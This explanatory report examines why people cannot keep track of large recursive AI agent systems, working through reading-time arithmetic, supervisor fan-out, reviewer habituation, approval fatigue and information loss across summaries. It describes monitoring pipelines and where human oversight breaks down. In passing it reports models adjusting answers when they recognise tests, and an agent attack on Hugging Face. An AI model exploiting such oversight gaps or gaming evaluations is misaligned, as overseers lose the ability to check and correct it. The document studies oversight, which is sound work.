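# Why people cannot keep track of large recursive AI agent systems, and what follows for oversight and accountability

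## What a recursive agent system is and what following it would require

A recursive agent system is a group of AI programs in which one program can delegate parts of its task to others, which can delegate parts of theirs in turn. Programmers already use tools that work this way, and in September 2026 OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem. Somebody has to answer for what such systems do, but that person may not be able to keep track of them. Judging whether they can requires some knowledge of how the systems work and a definition of "keeping track" that is neither trivial nor impossible to meet.

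### From a language model to a tree of agents

Every such system is built on a language model, a program that takes in text and writes a continuation one token at a time. A token is about three quarters of an English word. Developers train the model to predict the next token across a large share of the text that people have put online, adjusting billions of internal numbers called weights. Further training teaches it to answer questions, write code and use tools. A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) puts the window of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 272,000 tokens and shows that its answers get worse well before the text reaches that length, and sooner on harder tasks.

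By itself a language model only writes text. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop: the model chooses an action, such as a web search or a change to a file, the software carries it out, and the result goes back into the context for the next choice. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*, write the loop down. At step $t$ the model produces a thought $\tau_t$ and an action $a_t$, and receives an observation $o_t$. Call the three together $s_t$. For a question $q$, an answer $y$ and a last step $T$, the full record of the run, its transcript, is

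$$H = (q, s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T, y).$$

An agent's available actions can include starting another agent, called a sub-agent. The sub-agent receives only a brief $b$ that the first agent wrote. It has its own loop and its own transcript, which ends in a report $r$. The first agent then receives only that report, $o_t = r$, and not the rest of the transcript. A handover occurs each time an agent passes a task down or a report up. An agent that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the reports is an orchestrator.

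The purpose of delegating to sub-agents is to save context. A sub-agent can read forty web pages to find one date, and only the date enters the orchestrator's context window. Lan and colleagues count their system as a single agent with a clever way of managing its memory, because every sub-agent is the same model with a fresh context. That is a fair description of the engineering, but a person who has to check the work has another transcript to read for each fresh context.

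Suppose a company wants to know which of its 1,000 supplier contracts let the supplier raise prices without notice. A purchasing manager types the request. The orchestrator looks through the folder, finds ten categories of supplier with about a hundred contracts each, and starts ten sub-agents. The sub-agent for freight has too much to read in one window, so it starts ten sub-agents of its own and gives each of them ten contracts. These in turn start one agent per contract. The tree now has a depth of three (the number of levels below the first agent) and a branching factor of ten (the number of sub-agents each agent starts). With branching factor $k$ and depth $d$ the number of agents is

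$$N = 1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^d,$$

which here comes to 1,111.

The reports then go back up through the agents. The agent on contract 612 finds a clause that lets a haulier pass on fuel costs at rates it publishes "from time to time". This could count as a price rise without notice, but the agent treats it as a standard surcharge and reports that the contract is fine. The agent above merges ten such reports into half a page, the freight sub-agent merges ten half-pages into one page, and the orchestrator turns ten pages into a table and two paragraphs. The manager reads the two paragraphs. The delegation chain, the sequence of handovers from her request to the reading of contract 612, has four links, and she wrote only the first. An agent three levels below the orchestrator decided in passing, without asking her, that fuel surcharges do not count, and the agent on contract 613 may have decided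 the opposite.

### Three ways to organise the work

The manager's task did not need three levels. In SearchSwarm the sub-agents lack the tool for starting further agents, so delegation stops after one level. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an experimental function for jobs much like hers. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex reads a spreadsheet, starts one worker per row, waits for the batch and writes the results into a new spreadsheet. If a worker quits without reporting, its row shows an error. With this fixed design, the manager would get a table with a line for every contract, and the result for contract 612 would come directly from the agent that read it, not through a chain of summaries.

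Recursive calls are more flexible and harder to picture. Zhang and colleagues at MIT built software to let a model handle inputs far larger than its context window. The software stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session and shows the model only the input's length, a short opening section and instructions for accessing the rest. The model writes code, the session runs it and returns a shortened version of the output, and this repeats until the model sets a variable that holds the final answer. The code can also call the model itself, so a few lines can cut a file into a thousand slices and send each one to a fresh copy. The number of calls can grow in proportion to the length of the input, or to the square of that length when the task is to compare every passage with every other.

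In Zhang and colleagues' default setting, depth 1, the calls go to a plain language model that cannot call anything further, so the system they mainly tested was not fully recursive. They also tried depths 2 and 3, where the copies get their own Python sessions. The extra depth helped on some tasks and with some models. On OOLONG-Pairs, a test that requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a dataset, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. With GPT-5-mini answering the sub-calls, it scored 58.0 at depth 1, 65.5 at depth 2 and 76.0 at depth 3. On questions about large bodies of code, the scores at the same depths were 62, 66 and 58. The open model Qwen3-Coder did worse on average at greater depth, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to programming errors that spread into the sub-calls. They left "exploding sub-call costs" as a problem for later work. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026),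 a reproduction with two other open models, found that deeper recursion produced redundant calls and runaway token use.

Later work made whole agents the recursive unit. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), every sub-agent has the same tools and the same ability to start others as its parent, so a sub-agent that meets a difficult entry can write a script that launches its own sub-agents. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains a model to decide well when to delegate, how many children to start, what task to give each and how to combine the answers. People set the depth limit, but the model creates the tree of agents within that limit during the run, so nobody can draw the tree beforehand.

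No agent in the tree sees the whole computation either. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the computation as a stack of frames in which the running copy sees only the top one. An engineer can still print out the complete sequence.

Recursion without any rule can also continue indefinitely. *LCM* (2026) describes an agent that hands its entire task to a copy with an identical prompt, which does the same, and so on, so no work gets done. To prevent this, *LCM* requires each sub-agent that delegates to state which part of the task it is handing over and which part it is keeping. This rule makes the recursion end but doesn't affect whether a person could follow it.

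The third design has no fixed tree. OpenAI used it to work on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The question, open for some 90 years, was whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds growing without bound in finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its agents proved that it can. OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, and the group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages, or between eight and nine a second, and some 130 billion output tokens. These counts are OpenAI's own. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also describes 10,000 autonomous agents, working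 under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

The staff steered the groups through prompts, giving different groups different versions of the problem. After nearly 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents over from other problems and put the Euler result into their prompts. They also replaced the model with a further-trained version partway through. To spread good ideas between groups, they had Codex, an AI tool, consolidate the most useful insights from each. OpenAI says that it kept the agents isolated and monitored throughout, but its announcement does not describe how the 10,000 agents divided the work among themselves.

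Earlier agents cooperated less readily. The newsletter Understanding AI, drawing on interviews with OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, attributes the change to how OpenAI now trains some models: it puts them in environments with other agents, gives them messaging tools and rewards joint objectives. Brown said cooperation was very difficult to train because earlier models had learned to reason alone and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, says that models have learned to organise work themselves and concedes that he was wrong to expect people would need to design the organisation of agents much as they design a company. A system can also combine designs. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* notes that in the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face, leaders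 emerged according to what information they had found and shared, while many agents in the crowd ran their own sub-agents.

Groups this large may prove unnecessary and short-lived. Brown told interviewers that he had no evidence the proof needed 10,000 agents, that 1,000 might have done nearly as well, and that he would not give the multi-agent method even 10% of the credit. Understanding AI also reports Anthropic's finding that most of the gain for its model Claude Opus 5.5 came from going from one agent to ten. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam concludes from the wider data that more agents add speed but rather little ability on hard problems. In a September 2026 experiment by Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, a team completed one task that a solo agent failed, which suggests that teams can add ability, but the experiment covered few cases.

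Speed may be reason enough to keep buying agents, however. Economists use a parameter, $\lambda$, to describe how well a job divides among workers. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates it at 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of agents running a recent OpenAI model. In the usual form, $N$ workers go $N^\lambda$ times as fast as one, so 10,000 agents would finish between 100 and about 630 times as fast, if the estimate held at that size. They would still produce 10,000 transcripts, so on these figures a buyer who adds agents for speed has much more to oversee for each unit of work done.

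### What current products allow

Nested sub-agents are already available outside research. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found five that can start sub-agents, and they differ in who or what controls the delegation. Codex gives the model tools for starting, messaging and closing sub-agents, though OpenAI's documentation says that Codex uses them only when the user asks. OpenCode lets the model choose among specialist sub-agents with permissions fixed by the software. *Spine* (2026) counts Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code among the advanced coding tools that offer nested sub-agents.

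The default limits vary considerably between systems. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* gives the limits for Claude Code, and OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives them for OpenClaw, a personal assistant that works on the user's computer and in their accounts.

| Product | Levels of sub-agents by default | Can the user change the depth? | Default limit on agents at one time | Source |
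|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (late 2026) | 3 | Yes | 20 per session | Anthropic |
| Codex (May 2026) | 1 | Yes | 6 open threads | OpenAI |
| OpenClaw (2026) | 5 | Only downwards | 5 active children per agent | OpenClaw |

Claude Code has no limit on the total number of sub-agents in a session, so it could run the contract job with all 1,111 agents, in batches. rickhigh's *Claude Code and Agent SDK Subagents* quotes a release note that put the cap at five levels when nesting first shipped. In OpenClaw, agents at the maximum depth lose the tools for starting others. Five children per agent over five levels would still allow 3,905 sub-agents under one main agent if there were no separate cap on how many run at once. OpenAI advises users to keep the Codex default because a higher limit "can turn broad delegation instructions into repeated fan-out", and it lists cost and predictability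 among the risks of deeper recursion.

"Recursive" is also used in discussions of AI for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which in turn helps build still better AI. This is separate from the limits described here, because agents made up of other agents need not improve any AI. The 1,111 agents in the contract review do not change their model's weights, so the next job starts with the same model. Naam discusses the two ideas in separate essays, one on the feedback loop and one on agents in parallel. They can overlap, since a large group of agents can run AI research experiments and so speed up the development of the next model. But a company that banned all use of AI in AI research could still lose track of its contract review.

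### What it takes to follow a system

Following a system means knowing what it is doing, why, and what it will probably do next, early enough to intervene. The overseer is the person responsible for this. A system can meet some of these four conditions and fail others.

Following a system starts with seeing, which in the contract review means that the manager can find out which agent read contract 612 and what it did. Claude Code shows nested sub-agents as a tree, and the user can open any row. When a background sub-agent finishes successfully, its row disappears at once, and the user can open its transcript from a task list for 30 seconds. This works better for six agents than for a thousand. Understanding means knowing why the agent passed the fuel clause. That requires a transcript that shows the agent's real reasons and a reader with the time and expertise to weigh them. Predicting means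 being able to say how the system will treat the next surcharge, or what it will do if a file is missing.

Once agents act on the world, for example by writing to the hauliers, the most important part of following them is intervening in time. When a background sub-agent tries to do something that requires permission, Claude Code asks the user, names the sub-agent, and lets the user refuse that one action. A permission granted for the session covers every agent in it, so a manager who tires of the prompts can give up a check on all the agents with one answer.

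The philosopher Paul Humphreys (1950–2022), who studied computer simulation, already had a term for part of this, epistemic opacity. As the academic blog Crooked Timber paraphrases him, a process is opaque when the person who decides or is responsible cannot survey the steps between a known input and a known, useful output in good time. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the deadline. The contract review may be opaque to the manager on Friday afternoon but clear to an auditor who has three months. Opacity is not an objection by itself, and it is not unique to AI. Physicists relied on simulations whose steps they could not survey, and people are often opaque to one another. Crooked Timber suggests treating opacity as a trade-off between the value of the output and the effort of watching the process.

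Following a system has to mean knowing enough about it to notice and correct what goes wrong. If it meant knowing every step, nobody could follow a spreadsheet, let alone a firm with a thousand employees, and the claim that people cannot follow agents would be trivially true. The more harm an error could do, the more a person needs to know.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL set a similar standard in a June 2026 editorial in *Science*. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they ask for enough insight to keep oversight meaningful and hold that even partial understanding helps if it lets people catch risks early. They distinguish operational opacity from interactional opacity. Operational opacity arises when AI systems design and refine other AI systems, and people see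 the results but find the mechanisms harder to explain. Interactional opacity arises when agents communicate with each other in ways that drift from human language and reasoning, so their behaviour stays coherent to them but becomes hard for people to interpret.

Only interactional opacity is directly about agents composed of agents; the "recursive cycles" that Horvitz and West warn of under operational opacity are cycles of self-improvement. Every report on the 1,000 contracts could be in plain English and the manager would still not know about the fuel clause, so an overseer can lose track of a system even if its agents use no private language. Two of Horvitz and West's other worries apply more easily to recursive agent systems. Models may come to recognise when people are testing them and adjust their answers, which would make tests a poor guide to how they otherwise behave. People may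 also "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI", in which case their ability to follow it would matter little.

### The argument

The case that people cannot follow large recursive agent systems rests on five premises.

1. The system does more than people can read.
2. The reports that people get omit what matters.
3. Nobody can infer the behaviour of the whole from the behaviour of the parts.
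4. Nobody can infer the behaviour of each part from its training.
5. AI overseers, meaning AI systems that read or judge the work of other AI systems on a person's behalf, do not close the gap.

Therefore people cannot follow the system, and any form of accountability that presumes they can will fail.

This is an argument by elimination. An overseer might read everything, rely on reports, infer how the whole system behaves from its parts, infer how the parts behave from their training, or have a machine do the reading. Each premise rules out one of these methods. The premises also depend on one another. Volume alone is harmless if the reports are good, and poor reports matter less when somebody can go back and read the originals. A reliable AI overseer would weaken the argument most, because it could let a person follow the system even if the other four premises were true.

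The list of routes might also be incomplete. The manager could read fifty contracts chosen at random, which would tell her a fair amount about the error rate without following any agent. Sampling works for a thousand similar and reversible judgements, but much less well for catching the one agent in a thousand that does something nobody thought to look for. She could also restrict what the agents can do, so that less of their conduct needs following.

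How far the premises hold depends on the design. A Codex job with one level and a row per contract is very different from a system of 10,000 agents exchanging several messages a second, and evidence about one does not apply to the other without an argument. Even if people cannot follow a system, the claim that accountability will fail needs separate support, because a legal system can make an owner pay for harm the owner could not have foreseen.

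## How much the agents do and how much a person can read

The contract review takes 1,111 agents. Suppose each one leaves a transcript of 100,000 tokens, a long run but one that fits in the context window of a current model. That is 75,000 words, or five hours of reading at 250 words a minute. For $N$ transcripts of $L$ tokens each, the reading time in hours is

$$T = \frac{0.75\,N L}{250 \times 60}.$$

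The purchasing manager would have about 111 million tokens to read, which would take her about 5,600 hours, or 2.8 years at 2,000 working hours a year.

The transcript length is a guess, and the reading time depends heavily on it. An agent that opens one short contract and writes two lines might use only 10,000 tokens. If every agent did, the reading would take about 560 hours, or 14 weeks, and a manager who skimmed at four times the normal speed could finish in three and a half weeks. So at this size, reading everything would take very long but is not quite impossible. One more level of sub-agents would multiply these reading times by ten.

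She could save time by reading only the transcripts from the top of the tree. Those of the orchestrator and its ten sub-agents would take 55 hours to read, even if they were long. But she would miss the lowest level, which has nine-tenths of the agents, including the one that passed the fuel clause in contract 612.

Small jobs leave long records too. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five specialised agents. Researchers asked it which two of the US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The answer is just two city names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages and left a log of 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour to read. Passi and Singh add that users often cannot work out from such records why the system changed its strategy or why one agent's reply counted as authoritative.

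Some companies already run far more than 1,111 agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month, or over 370 a second. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one to two transcripts per 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Through this process, people therefore see about one transcript in one or two million. At five hours each, even those 50 cases would take about six people a full working week to review.

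The engineers who started the agents also look at the results, so the total human attention is larger than this. The counts are Anthropic's own, though Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor key metrics. The fifth premise concerns how far anyone should trust the machines that do the rest of the reading.

The amount of work behind a finished product hardly matters when people can check the product by itself. A single reader would need about 3,250 working years to read the 130 billion output tokens behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but a mathematician can check the proof without reading any of the messages that led to it. The manager, however, can check her table only by going back to the contracts.

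### How many agents one person can supervise

A supervisor does not have to read everything a machine does, only to attend to it often enough. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, worked out what this means for a person in charge of several robots. A robot's neglect time, $NT$, is how long it can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The interaction effort, $IE$, is roughly the time the person spends on it at each intervention. One robot then takes up a fraction $IE/(IE+NT)$ of the person's time, and the number that one person can run, called the fan-out, is the inverse:

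$$FO = \frac{IE + NT}{IE}.$$

When interventions are short, this is close to the time a machine can be left alone divided by the time each intervention takes. If an agent works for 30 minutes before it needs a person, who then spends five minutes checking and redirecting it, the fan-out is $(30 + 5)/5 = 7$. The 1,111 agents running at once would then need 159 supervisors. The manager could supervise them all alone with five-minute checks only if each agent could work unattended for over 92 hours at a time.

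Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested a close variant of the formula in which the numerator is the time a robot stays usefully active after a command. Groups of eight people, each with 18 robots, raced to find ten targets in a simulated maze. With robots that stopped at the first obstacle, people kept an average of 1.5 of the 18 active. With robots that could plan a way round obstacles, they kept 5.1 active, and 9.1 in a less cluttered maze. More autonomy therefore let people keep many more robots active, but more speed had the opposite effect. Making one type of robot five times faster cut the number active from 4.4 to 1.6.

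*Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's summary of an Anthropic study of its own users, reports that the median turn in Claude Code lasts only about 45 seconds. If the user needs 15 seconds to take in the result and reply, the fan-out, or the number of agents one person can keep busy, is four.

Longer turns would raise that number only if checking time didn't grow with them. Olsen and Goodrich warn that the two quantities are not independent, and give the example of a robot that can reason alone for a long time but needs its instructions in formal logic, so that the effort of instructing it cancels the gain. With agents the link is more direct, since an agent left alone for longer leaves more work to check. If checking takes a fixed fraction $c$ of the working time, then $IE = c \cdot NT$ and

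$$FO = \frac{c \cdot NT + NT}{c \cdot NT} = 1 + \frac{1}{c}.$$

The neglect time cancels out, so it doesn't affect how many agents a person can supervise. Someone who can check an hour's work in six minutes can supervise 11 agents, whether those agents run for an hour or a week between checks.

Even this is probably an overestimate. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing takes longer with every robot added, and recalling takes longer when the robots are in very different situations. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) treats the formula as an attempt at an upper bound for identical vehicles that operate independently, but agents in a tree depend on one another's reports. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence in simulations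 that operators may do better when they work below their maximum capacity.

The larger problem with borrowing the formula is that fan-out measures how many machines a person can keep productive, not how many they can check for mistakes. A person can see that a robot has stopped after hitting a rock, but the agent on contract 612 finished its job and reported normally. Olsen and Goodrich saw a mild form of this problem in their robots, which could close in on a target at full speed while heading into a dead end. To use the formula for catching mistakes, we would have to redefine neglect time as the time before a mistake does irreversible harm, which might be a few seconds for an agent that can delete files.

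### What reviewers do when the volume rises

Software companies have already had a version of this overload. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double engineers' output with AI within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are merged. By April 2026 it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The typical change had also grown longer.

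The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number he or she approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer can read closely and have nothing to add, but it seems that the amount of careful review barely changed and that reviewers approved the extra pull requests with little scrutiny. Reviewers do not seem to have neglected AI-written code in particular, because those pull requests were as likely as others to get a human review and drew slightly more comments.

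Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality. They note that this measure misses defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or perhaps much of the earlier human review had added little. Either would mean that people can read less of the code without harm for a while, at least when developers can test and reverse it. The company was an unusually keen adopter with no limit on AI spending, so the overload may be milder elsewhere. Anthropic, another keen adopter, has the same bottleneck in human code review, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

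Reviewers may also relax with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers in public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient with everyone.

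Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this best, partly because the reviewers who became more approving were the ones who commented less. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. All four main agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved.

Anthropic's data on permission prompts come closer to separating habit from justified trust. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default required the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence of habit. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session,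 it replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had no data of their own to lose. Developers working on their own projects might well do better, but even if they caught three times as many of the commands, they would still miss more than half.

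Many users had already stopped checking commands before they ran. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let commands run without approval, and in almost every case the rule was broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue".

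Two findings are more favourable to human overseers. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its individual actions, which suggests that people still use their judgement when the decision is rare and its purpose is clear. Full automatic approval also rises from 20% among new users to over 40% among the most experienced, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the earlier study, yet the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises too, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may have stopped checking each step and instead watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. Part of the rise in automatic approval may only be people changing a default setting they never liked, according to the study's text as reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Watching also works for an agent on the screen, but the manager cannot watch 1,111 agents.

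### Why attention fails before time runs out

The testers' drop from 17% to 5% happened within single sessions, before anyone had run out of time to read. Psychologists had seen similar drops long before agents existed, and *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), an essay on the Claude Code data, recounts the main results. Between 1948 and 1950, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for rare irregular movements. Their accuracy fell steeply within the first half hour and stayed low. This loss of vigilance is worst when there is almost nothing to find, as is the case with good agents. If one run in 1,000 contains a fault and each transcript takes five hours to read, a reader will go 5,000 hours on average between faults.

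Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate what they can and leave a person to monitor the rest and take over when something fails. But because the system usually runs well, the person gets little practice at the task and loses track of the system's current state, and so is least prepared when it needs help. The essay's example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, after the autopilot disengaged and pilots with little practice in manual flying made wrong decisions. A purchasing manager who has not read a haulage contract for three years is in a similar but much less dangerous position, and may no longer notice that "from time to time" lets the haulier act whenever it chooses.

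People also tend to let an automated aid replace their own checking, a habit known as automation bias. In a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, participants with an aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to flag, while participants without one missed 3% of the same problems. The manager's two-paragraph summary is an aid of this kind. If it lists no fuel surcharges, she is likely to conclude that there are none, whereas without a summary she would have checked.

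These experiments used dials and simulated cockpits, so their percentages should not be applied to people reading transcripts. The effect in Anthropic's test went in the same direction, though, which is a problem for any law or company policy that counts a person at a screen as a safeguard. Adding more approvers may not solve this. The same essay cites research by DORA, a long-running programme on software delivery, in which approval by outside boards delayed changes at large companies without reducing the share that failed. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals, which would at least address the habit itself.

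### Overseeing agents in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh, of the research institute Data & Society, studied what careful oversight involves when experts have time for it. They observed and talked with a team of biologists and computer scientists in a computational biology laboratory as the team tested agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. The team sets a task, runs the agents under fixed conditions and then examines the outputs and logs, rather than watching the agents continuously.

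Passi and Singh draw on this and other research to distinguish three practices: auditing after the run, monitoring during it, and steering, which means setting limits and giving guidance before it starts. All three require a person to know what the system can do, see what it is doing and have some control over it. Products tend to offer controls, such as a pause button or an approval prompt, without giving the user enough information to know when to use them.

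Auditing caught an error that did not show in the results. In one task, an agent was supposed to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off, by calculating averages for each fly and then averaging across the group. Its final numbers fell within the permitted margin, and the team at first counted the run as a success. When they checked its method, they found that it had used one fly's data to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. An overseer who checked only the answer would have approved a method that could fail badly on the next set of flies.

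At its best, monitoring needed very little reading, because a glance at one plot can replace much of the log. In another task, the agent had to label a fly's leg as planted or swinging at each moment. Ryo, the lead researcher, began with a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in opposite phase, something has already gone wrong.

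Ryo knew of one error that such a check can miss. Python numbers video frames from zero and MATLAB from one. If an agent moves data between them without correcting for this, every label is off by one frame, but the plot still looks plausible. To steer an agent, a user can restrict its files, tools and budget, or break the task into smaller steps beforehand, but must anticipate what might go wrong to choose the right limits.

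Cases from one laboratory cannot show how often such errors occur, and these tasks, unlike most work, had reference answers. But the cases show that expertise can substitute for reading. Ryo could check the work quickly because he knew what a walking fly looks like. The manager might likewise look straight at the hauliers, if she knows that surcharges turn up there. Expertise helps little with an error that the expert has not thought of.

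### Reading a sample

Nobody expects the head of a large firm to read everything the staff write, but in a firm other people share the supervision. A firm with the same shape as the contract review, in which everyone above the lowest level is in charge of ten others, would have 111 human supervisors, each following only ten people. In the agent system, those 111 supervisors are agents, and the manager is the only person.

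A better version of the objection is that auditors and factory inspectors learn a lot from samples. If a fault occurs in a fraction $p$ of runs, the chance of meeting it at least once in $n$ runs chosen at random is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If a fault occurs in one run per 1,000, reading 3,000 randomly chosen runs gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of runs, so 3,000 would be enough for Anthropic's tens of millions of transcripts a week as well as for a much smaller system. At five hours per run, reading that sample would take 15,000 hours. For a fault that occurs once in a million runs, the same chance would require a sample of three million.

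The manager can sample faster if she compares contracts with rows in the table and ignores the transcripts. If the agents misread 50 of the 1,000 contracts, a random sample of 50 would include at least one misread contract about 93% of the time. Checking the sample at ten minutes per contract would take roughly a day. Sampling is therefore a good answer to the first premise for errors that the agents make often. Since the agents all run on the same model, finding one misread fuel clause might also lead her to many others.

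Reading a sample works poorly when the danger is a single bad run. If one agent among the 1,111 has done something seriously wrong, such as sending confidential prices to a supplier, reading 100 transcripts gives her a $100/1{,}111$ chance of finding it, or 9%. For a 95% chance she would have to read 1,056 of them. She could improve the odds by reading the riskiest runs first, but she would need either a good guess about which those are or a machine that has read them all.

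The formula also assumes that the reader recognises every fault in the sampled runs. If the reader recognises a fault only with probability $q$, the chance of finding one falls to $1 - (1 - pq)^n$. If $q$ is 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, reading 3,000 runs gives about a 34% chance instead of 95%. Someone reading a transcript slowly should do better than someone clicking through prompts, but nobody reads 3,000 transcripts that way. Sampling after the run is also too late to stop the agents from sending or deleting anything.

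## What is lost when one agent hands work to another

The purchasing manager cannot read 111 million tokens, so almost everything she knows about the contract review comes from reports. The second premise is that those reports omit what matters. Any useful report omits nearly everything, so the premise holds only if agents drop things the manager would have wanted to know and she cannot easily recover them.

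### What goes down and what comes back

A sub-agent has only its brief to work from, so information can be lost before it starts. Lan and colleagues observed that when SearchSwarm's sub-agents received only a bare instruction, they tended to search aimlessly or re-establish facts the main agent already had. The researchers therefore require the main agent to write each brief as if to a new colleague, explaining why the subtask matters, what has been established, what is still uncertain and which approaches have already been tried.

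The manager asked about price rises "without notice", perhaps because a haulier had raised its prices that way the year before. She didn't mention the haulier, and three agents rewrote her request before it reached the agent reading contract 612. The last brief may have asked only whether the contract had a price-variation clause. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which classifies failures among agents that keep private information, lists "scope distortion" as one way delegation goes wrong.

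Information can also be lost when a sub-agent reports back. In SearchSwarm, a sub-agent's context window holds 64,000 tokens. If the sub-agent runs out of room, the software rolls it back one round and makes it answer immediately. Unless the sub-agent mentions this in its report, the main agent cannot tell whether it finished the work or was forced to answer early.

In the contract review, the orchestrator receives ten reports. If each is 1,000 tokens long, the orchestrator receives 10,000 tokens, or one for every 11,100 tokens in the transcripts of the agents below it.

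Most of what is lost isn't worth passing on, since a transcript consists largely of contract text the company already has and searches that found nothing useful. But each higher level has much less space per contract. The agent above contract 612 has half a page for ten contracts, or about 37 words each. The freight sub-agent has seven or eight words for each of its hundred. If the orchestrator's two paragraphs come to 200 words, it has one word for every five contracts. Those paragraphs will mention a single contract only if an agent lower down marked it as unusual, and the agent on contract 612 marked it as fine.

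### Why a later summary cannot repair an earlier one

A more capable orchestrator would not have recovered the fuel clause from the reports. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, explains why. Let $X$ be some fact about the contracts, $Y$ everything that the lower agents report to the agent above them, and $Z$ the summary that this agent writes. If it has no other access to the contracts, $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, and

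$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

Here $I(X;Y)$, the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$, measures how much knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. A summary can therefore keep all of the report's information about the contracts or lose some of it, but cannot add to it.

Let $X$ be whether contract 612 allows surcharges without notice. Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand, so the answer carries one bit of information. If the agent would report "fine" either way, its report carries zero bits about $X$. Every summary further up also carries zero bits about $X$, unless some other report bears on the question.

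The theorem only sets an upper limit on how much information gets through. A summary can still keep every relevant fact, and one clear page may be far more useful to the manager than the hundred pages behind it. The limit applies only while the agent above relies on reports. If the orchestrator opens contract 612 itself, it can learn facts that the reports left out.

Citations offer such a route. SearchSwarm's sub-agents must give a source for every important conclusion, because otherwise the main agent could not tell a well-supported finding from an invented one. Lan and colleagues also removed training examples in which the model cited sources that did not exist, so somebody has to open a citation before relying on it. Citations also do little to reveal omissions. The report on contract 612 could cite the contract in support of "fine" without giving anyone a reason to check the contract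 itself.

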